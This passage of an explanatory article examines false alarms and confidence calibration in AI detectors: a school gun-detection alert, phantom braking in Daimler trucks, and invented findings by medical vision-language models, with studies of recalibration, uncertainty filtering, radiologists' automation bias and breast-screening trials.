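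A corrected score would probably not have stopped the alert. Omnilert's stated policy is to send anything that could be a gun to trained people, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. This is reasonable if a check takes little effort. If overlooking a gun is 100,000 times as bad as interrupting the safety staff for a minute, a check is justified whenever the probability of a gun is above about 1 in 100,000, so even 1 in 11,000 is enough. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that the company and the superintendent both maintained that the system had worked as intended. They were right in the narrow sense that it sent a possible gun to people to check.

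The threshold for sending armed officers needs to be much higher, because a false alarm can get someone killed. An accurate probability might have helped here, since a principal who reads that about one alert in a hundred needs the police may be more cautious than one who reads "90%". But it is unclear whether the Kenwood principal saw the rating at all, or how people respond to such numbers.

The cancellation was better evidence than any score. Suppose an alert has a 1% chance of being real, and the safety staff cancel 99% of false alerts and mistakenly cancel 5% of real ones. A cancellation then multiplies the odds of a gun, initially 1 to 99, by 0.05 / 0.99, which lowers the probability to about 1 in 2,000. The staff had cancelled the alert by 7:06, but the principal was still acting on it at 7:17, and recalibrating the detector would not have made her aware of the cancellation.

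The staff may have done better than the company's reviewers because they had more to look at. The company sent them the image, a short video and the camera's location. A bag of chips that looks like a gun in one frame may be easy to recognize when its owner moves. The principal had the video too, but she paused it to enlarge the picture, and according to the lawsuit she forwarded a screenshot. The still picture left out the movement, which could most easily have corrected the mistake.

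The number of people who receive an alert also affects the risk. If 4,000 false alerts each go to 15 people, there are 60,000 chances for someone to act on one. Even if recipients make that mistake only once in 60,000 times, we should expect about one unnecessary police response. Sending each alert to three people would reduce that to 0.2. The inspector general therefore recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts. The other recommendations were to use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and to train staff and police twice a year.

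A detector that ranked guns above other objects more reliably would also reduce the risk, which calibration alone would not do.

### A clarinet in Florida and a hidden gun in Nashville

Human review does not always stop a false alert. In December 2025, a gun detection system at a Florida school flagged a clarinet, and the alert passed human review. At Kenwood, the first reviewer also approved the picture, and Omnilert's spokesperson later insisted that the object looked like a gun to most people. The police showed Allen the same picture, and he thought it looked like a bag of chips. When an object resembles a gun in a still image, a human reviewer may repeat the detector's mistake. A second camera angle might reveal the difference even when a calibrated score could not.

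Missing a real gun can be far worse than raising a false alert. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, fired ten shots in the cafeteria within 17 seconds. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then shot himself. The school's Omnilert system was active but did not detect the gun. The company confirmed to Undark that the gun had not been "brandished within the field of view of cameras running visual gun detection".

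The wording doesn't make clear whether cameras not connected to the software could have captured it. Omnilert has since recommended that schools turn on gun detection for all eligible cameras where they can. Landymore reports in *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* that a student injured in the shooting is suing Omnilert and the company that installed the system.

If the gun was out of view, no confidence score could have helped, because the system had no image of it to score. Lowering the threshold would have produced more false alerts about other objects without detecting the gun. A metal detector, which does not need a line of sight, might have found it. A school could also estimate in advance which areas its cameras cover and how much of the day a concealed gun would stay out of view. That estimate would describe the system's limits better than any confidence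 score.

The false alert at Kenwood and the missed gun at Antioch are opposite errors, although critics of the Kenwood alert sometimes cite both as proof that the software is unreliable. A stricter threshold might have prevented the false alert, but it would also make the system more likely to miss a partly visible gun. Choosing between thresholds requires knowing how many guns each one would miss, and schools don't have that figure.

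### Braking when the road is clear

An automatic emergency braking system uses radar, cameras or both to detect obstacles ahead. It estimates how soon the vehicle will hit an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond in time. When the vehicle brakes for no visible reason, drivers call it phantom braking.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating this in trucks made by Daimler. It began a preliminary evaluation in May 2023 and a more detailed engineering analysis on 23 October 2025. The document opening that analysis, NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), covers an estimated 250,000 Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 trucks from model years 2017 to 2022. After removing duplicates, NHTSA had 347 reports that may relate to the problem. Of these, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and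 one a death.

Daimler replied that the vast majority of false activations are very short and slow the truck by five miles per hour (about 8 km/h). A car following 20 metres behind would take about nine seconds to close the gap at that difference in speed, so most of them would be harmless. The crashes presumably involved longer or harder braking, or drivers following closely.

The 347 reports amount to about one for every 720 trucks, but they aren't enough to determine how often the trucks brake falsely. A driver who feels a brief tug may never report it, and another may report false braking because they missed a real hazard. To calculate a rate, NHTSA would need recordings of every activation, along with the distance driven.

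Comparing the braking systems is more informative. The trucks came with either one of three versions of Detroit Assurance or Wabco OnGuard. NHTSA found that the three Detroit Assurance versions were failing at similar rates, while OnGuard had significantly fewer claims on the same models and model years. This suggests that the braking system makes a difference, although owners who chose OnGuard might drive on different roads or report problems less often. Fewer claims also do not prove that OnGuard is safer, because it might brake too late for real obstacles more often.

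NHTSA describes the suspected problem as a system that "may inaccurately identify an object". The document does not name the sensor responsible, and it does not establish that a false object caused any of the crashes. Drivers reported no apparent obstruction, which fits at least three explanations:

- The system detected an obstacle where there was nothing, which would be a hallucinated object.
- It detected a real object, such as a bridge or a parked car beside a bend, but wrongly placed it in the truck's path.
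- It detected a real vehicle ahead but misjudged its distance or speed.

In 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into unexpected braking by Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y, and it closed the inquiry in 2026. Tesla had begun selling these models without radar in 2021, so many of them relied on cameras. In May 2026, Hyundai announced a recall involving camera software. Cameras are more clearly involved in these two cases than in the Daimler case, but the cause was not necessarily a hallucinated object. Camera software can also brake falsely because it misjudges the distance to a real car, and the closing of NHTSA's inquiry is not evidence of what the cameras detected.

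### What a better estimate would change on the road

The cause of false braking determines whether a better confidence score would help. If the system reports an obstacle on an empty road, a calibrated probability that the obstacle exists could prevent hard braking. If it brakes for a bridge, the object is real, so that probability should be close to 1 and would not prevent the braking. The system would need to estimate how likely the truck is to hit the bridge, which depends on the bridge's height and the truck's path.

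Where existence is the uncertain part, a vehicle can use a probability more flexibly than a school can, because it can brake gently. Here are some invented costs for a truck on a motorway:

| Action | Cost if the road is clear | Cost if there is an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Brake gently | 1 | 40 |
| Brake hard | 10 | 5 |

If p is the probability of an obstacle, the expected loss is 100p for doing nothing, 1 + 39p for braking gently and 10 − 5p for braking hard. Doing nothing has the lowest expected loss when p is below 1/61, or 1.6%, braking hard when p is above 9/44, or 20%, and braking gently in between. An overconfident system that turns a real probability of 5% into a score of 0.5 would brake hard when it should brake gently. Thresholds tuned on recorded drives would be less useful here, because the losses change with how closely another vehicle is following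 and whether the road is icy.

Waiting for more evidence is another option, but it uses up distance. A truck at 90 km/h travels 5 metres in the 0.2 seconds a camera needs to record four more frames at 20 frames per second. Random noise will probably have disappeared by then, but a shadow under a bridge may appear in all four frames and make the system more confident in its mistake, especially if it treats the frames as independent evidence. Suppose the odds of an obstacle start at 1 to 1,000 and each frame, taken alone, would triple them. Four independent frames would raise the odds to 81 to 1,000, a probability of 7.5%, whereas four copies of the same error justify only 3 to 1,000, or 0.3%. Given the values in the table, the first probability justifies gentle braking and the second justifies none.

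As with the smoke camera, a second sensor that makes different mistakes would help more. Radar does not respond to shadows, and a camera may recognise a bridge that radar cannot distinguish from a stopped truck. But if both sensors have to agree before the vehicle brakes, it will fail to brake whenever either misses a real obstacle. NHTSA's comparison of the Daimler systems would be more useful to engineers if it included what each sensor detected in the seconds before the truck braked.

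## False findings in medical images

A radiologist, a doctor who interprets scans, usually has much longer to check a doubtful detection than a truck's braking system does. If a radiologist reviews everything the software reports, a false finding affects the patient only when the radiologist accepts it.

A finding's form affects how easy it is to check. A breast cancer detector can mark a place on the scan, so the radiologist knows where to look and can dismiss a false mark. If the radiologist accepts it, the clinic recalls the woman for more tests, which may include a biopsy (the removal of a tissue sample). *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German screening programme, lists anxiety and unnecessary, invasive and costly procedures among the harms of false positives.

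A vision-language model that drafts a report can invent a finding without marking on the image what it refers to. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* includes the X-ray of a 35-year-old man with fluid around his heart and left lung. The model MedVersa described the fluid correctly but also reported a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) that he did not have. The treating doctor may read only the report. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* warns that an invented finding can lead to a wrong diagnosis, and that naming the wrong side can lead to a procedure on the wrong half of the chest.

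### Overconfident answers

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested whether vision-language models' confidence indicates when their answers about medical images are likely to be wrong. They asked eight open, general-purpose models 2,012 questions from three collections: 451 from VQA-RAD, 1,061 from the English part of SLAKE and 500 from VQA-Med-2019. A third of the questions had yes-or-no answers, and the rest were open-ended.

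They measured confidence in two ways. One was to ask each question 20 times and take the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. The other was to ask the model to state a number. The table uses agreement:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 0.340 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 0.307 |
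| InternVL3-2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 0.227 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 0.204 |
| InternVL3-38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 0.231 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 0.213 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 0.285 |

Every model was overconfident by 19 to 34 percentage points, and the larger models were no better calibrated than the smaller ones. Telling the models to reason step by step or warning them that confident mistakes would count against them did not consistently help.

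Recalibration on labelled questions worked much better. For the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average calibration error of stated confidence fell as follows:

| Questions | Before | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.243 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| Open | 0.419 | 0.042 | 0.035 |

A second measure, which puts the same number of answers in each bin, fell only to about 0.10. Some of that remaining error may be noise, because each test used a fifth of the questions (about 134 yes-or-no and 268 open).

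These repairs leave the ranking of answers almost unchanged. Byun and colleagues therefore added a second signal called VASE, which compares a model's repeated answers to the original image with its answers to an altered version. A high VASE score suggests that the answer has little support in the image. They combined the two signals with an extended form of Platt scaling:

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × c + b × h + d)))

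Here c is the confidence, h is the VASE score, and a, b and d are constants fitted to labelled answers. If a = 3, b = −2 and d = −1, an answer with a confidence of 0.95 and a VASE score of 1.5 gets a new score of 0.24, while one with a confidence of 0.70 and a VASE score of 0.2 gets 0.67. The less confident answer now ranks higher, which Platt scaling on confidence alone cannot do.

The table shows the AUROC before and after this change:

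| Model | Yes or no, agreement | Yes or no, stated | Open, agreement | Open, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.551 → 0.639 | 0.600 → 0.608 | 0.643 → 0.750 | 0.710 → 0.771 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.663 → 0.677 | 0.522 → 0.545 | 0.764 → 0.789 | 0.614 → 0.742 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.598 → 0.597 | 0.558 → 0.547 | 0.706 → 0.725 | 0.603 → 0.703 |

Across all eight models, AUROC rose by an average of 5.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. It rose by 7.3 points on open questions, and by 10.1 points on open questions with stated confidence, which initially ranked answers poorly. For yes-or-no questions, the difference between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" was a better second signal than VASE. Calibration error stayed about as low as with ordinary recalibration. As few as 10 to 25 labelled examples gave most of the benefit, and more than 100 to 200 added little.

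Even the highest AUROC in the table, 0.789, means that a wrong answer outranks a right one in about a fifth of pairs. VASE may also be less useful for other models. In *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (2026), VASE averaged an AUROC of 0.596 over 16 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.679 for a newer method. Both studies count every kind of wrong answer, including overlooked diseases, so they do not measure invented findings separately.

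### Invented findings in reports

Error rates for reports vary widely with the model and how errors are counted. *HalluCXR* (2026) found hallucinations in 62% to 82% of models' descriptions of chest X-rays, including 71% for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study of an AI system built for chest X-rays, in which reviewers found false-positive findings in 11.3% of the system's preliminary reports and 9.7% of radiologists' reports.

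Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *UniVRSE*, counted single claims instead of whole reports and tested whether an uncertainty score could flag the invented ones. A language model split each report into claims and turned each claim into a question. The model under test then answered every question ten times with the original X-ray and again with a noisy copy. For each possible answer, the method computes

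2 × P(answer, original image) − P(answer, noisy image),

converts the results into probabilities with softmax, and takes their entropy. Suppose "yes, there is fluid" has a probability of 0.9 with the original image. If noise lowers this to 0.5, the entropy is 0.65 bits. If the probability stays at 0.9, the entropy is 0.89 bits, so the claim looks more doubtful.

| Model | Invented claims, CheXpertPlus | AUROC, CheXpertPlus | Invented claims, IU-Xray | AUROC, IU-Xray |
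|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 25.4% | 59.0 | 9.6% | 63.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 30.1% | 61.7 | 21.3% | 81.7 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 75.2% | 62.5 | 71.6% | 78.1 |

The score worked worst on MedGemma, the model that hallucinated least. If the scores of true and invented claims followed bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of the invented claims would mean flagging about 72% of all MedGemma's claims on CheXpertPlus for a radiologist. The figure would be about 43% for HuatuoGPT on IU-Xray, the best case in the table.

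A detector trained on labelled findings can do better. *ReXTrust* (2024), which uses a model's internal signals, reached an AUROC of 0.90 on clinically relevant findings. RadFlag, which checks agreement between repeated reports, reached 0.80 on all findings in the same study, but only 0.56 to 0.74 in tests by Liao and colleagues. An AUROC measured on one model and set of labels is evidently a poor predictor of the AUROC on another.

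Liao and colleagues labelled a claim as invented if the radiologist's original report contradicted or did not support it, but the original report can be wrong. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) had radiologists judge reports against the images instead. The radiologists accepted only 39.4% of 970 generated reports, and also rejected 30 of the 97 original ones. A common automatic measure, which compares the diagnoses extracted from the generated and original reports, showed no positive correlation with the radiologists' verdicts. Another measure, GREEN, which gives more weight to clinically important errors, had a correlation of 0.70.

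Kontogeorgis and colleagues also tried conformal methods that present several draft reports, with a target of at least one acceptable draft in 70% of cases. When they set the thresholds from the radiologists' verdicts, the most stable method had to present an average of 8.6 of the ten available drafts. A radiologist would probably take longer to read that many drafts than to write a report.

### How much to withhold

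A hospital could withhold the reports a model is least certain about. In *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had a model write ten more reports for each X-ray and measured uncertainty by how much these disagreed with the original. Withholding the most uncertain 20% of reports raised the average GREEN score of the rest by a relative 10%, which would take a score of 0.30 to 0.33.

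The same method can also score individual sentences. The most uncertain sentence in a report was the least accurate 82.9% of the time, but the least uncertain sentence was the most accurate only 59.1% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower figure to sentences that the model invents with confidence. The report-level score also barely tracked accuracy for X-rays with a pneumothorax, which made up only about 1% of the training cases. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.08 for these X-rays, compared with −0.53 overall.

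Withholding many more answers can raise accuracy in a partly misleading way. In *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) filtered GPT-4o's answers to 706 questions about medical images. When they withheld the 53% of answers with the highest semantic entropy, accuracy on the rest was 76.3%, up from 51.7% for the full set. But 88% of the remaining questions were only about the type of scan, the viewing plane or the organ. Even if the filter had not improved accuracy within any type of question, this change in the mix of questions would have raised overall accuracy to about 69%.

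The filter did little for questions about the patient's diagnosis. GPT-4o answered 13.6% of these correctly. The filter withheld 114 of its 125 answers, and only four of the remaining eleven were right. It kept 31 of GPT-4.1's answers, of which three were right, a slightly lower share than before filtering. Both models are now old, but the result shows why a filter's accuracy should be reported separately for diagnoses.

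Deleting doubtful sentences has a similar drawback. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a training method that reduced the calibration error of sentence-level confidence by about 40%. But when the researchers kept only the sentences with the highest confidence, the GREEN score fell from 0.262 to 0.097 because the reports lost correct findings too. They recommend flagging doubtful sentences for a radiologist instead.

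### Will the doctor catch the error?

Flagging helps only if the doctor judges the finding independently, and a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives reason to doubt that doctors do. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, after seeing a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The radiologists, including very experienced ones, were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

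A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested false marks directly. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, in 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Some of the false marks were on real but harmless features, such as a slight widening where one artery branches off another, so they resemble the hydrant reported as a person. The table compares the two studies:

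| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same scans rated unremarkable, false AI marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The false marks did not change how many brain scans the very experienced readers rated as unremarkable. One possible reason is that a mark shows the reader what to check, whereas a category for a whole mammogram does not. If so, an invented sentence in a report may be harder to reject than a false mark. But each figure for the brain scans comes from only 30 readings, and the brain scan and mammogram tasks differ in many other ways.

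Dratsch and colleagues' experiment probably overstates the danger in practice, since a product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms would soon lose its users' trust. Its figures also do not measure false findings alone, because a wrong category can be too low. However, a general warning may not protect readers. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable.

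It is less clear whether a confidence score beside each finding would help. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reviewed their own ratings after seeing the AI's level of suspicion. Some changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. A score can therefore make a reader more confident without new evidence from the image.

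*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainees saw numerical risk estimates for breast images, some of them wrong. Each number came with a written interpretation, so the results don't show how much influence the number had on its own. A better test would give two groups of readers the same AI findings but show calibrated scores to only one group. Researchers could then count the false and real findings each group accepts. The scores might lead readers to accept fewer false findings overall but make false findings with high confidence scores even harder to reject.

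### Screening trials

In large breast screening programmes, AI support has generally not increased false alarms. In the Swedish trial MASAI, the software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, with the software's findings as support. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives these results for MASAI and two other programmes:

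| Programme | Cancers found per 1,000 women, without → with AI | False alarms, without → with AI | Share of recalled women with cancer, without → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | 5.1 → 6.1 | 1.5% of women in both groups | 24.8% → 28.3% |
| National programme, Denmark | 7.0 → 8.2 | 2.39% → 1.63% of women | 22.6% → 33.6% |
| PRAIM, Germany | 5.7 → 6.7 | not given; recalls 38.3 → 37.4 per 1,000 | 14.9% → 17.9% |

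Only MASAI assigned women to the two groups at random, so its results are the most reliable of the three. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, later figures from the trial showed 12% fewer cancers appearing between screenings in the AI group. This suggests that the false-alarm rate stayed stable without an increase in missed cancers, although the reduction was not statistically significant.

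Other studies of AI in breast screening have found mixed effects on recalls. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled six studies and found 0.95 times as many recalls with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.12). Recalls fell by about a fifth in Denmark but rose by 13% in a Spanish programme. The review concludes that the effect depends on the threshold and on how radiologists settle disagreements, not on the algorithm.

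These trials test the whole screening process, including its human checks. A false alarm in MASAI is a woman recalled without having cancer, so the false-alarm rate doesn't measure how many false marks the software made or how many the radiologists dismissed. The results are compatible with the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, because wrong advice can sway individual readers without raising the total number of false alarms if it is rare enough or if a second reader corrects it. MASAI used a risk score to sort mammograms into groups, which shows that a score can be useful without being a calibrated probability.

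### From screening detectors to general models

Even a narrow system can perform differently in a new hospital. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports tests of a chest X-ray classifier on three outside collections. According to the collections' labels, 47% to 64% of the findings the classifier reported were false. Its confidence separated these from the correct ones with an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.69. For findings it had not reported, the AUROC was 0.70 to 0.84, so its confidence was better at revealing missed findings than false ones.

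A screening detector looks for one disease in one type of image, and its operators can adjust a threshold until the number of patients recalled is acceptable. A general vision-language model writes a report that can contain any finding, and no single threshold controls them all. The report can also refer to things outside the image. For instance, models often compare an X-ray with an earlier one they never received.

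A general model may also produce far more text to check. In the comparison that included the false pneumothorax, the median length of a report was 5 words for radiologists and 275 for MedGemma. A radiologist who has to verify every claim in such a report may save no time.

A general model's output also depends on the text it receives with the image. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, models invented findings in 81.4% of assessments when they received only the image, and in 67.4% when they also received clinical information about the patient. The improvement may come partly from guessing what such a patient is likely to have, since Asadi and colleagues found that these models can diagnose diseases without any image. A screening trial of a detector that receives only mammograms cannot test for this. A comparable trial for written reports would have to randomly assign radiologists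 to work with or without AI drafts, then count the invented findings in the reports they sign.
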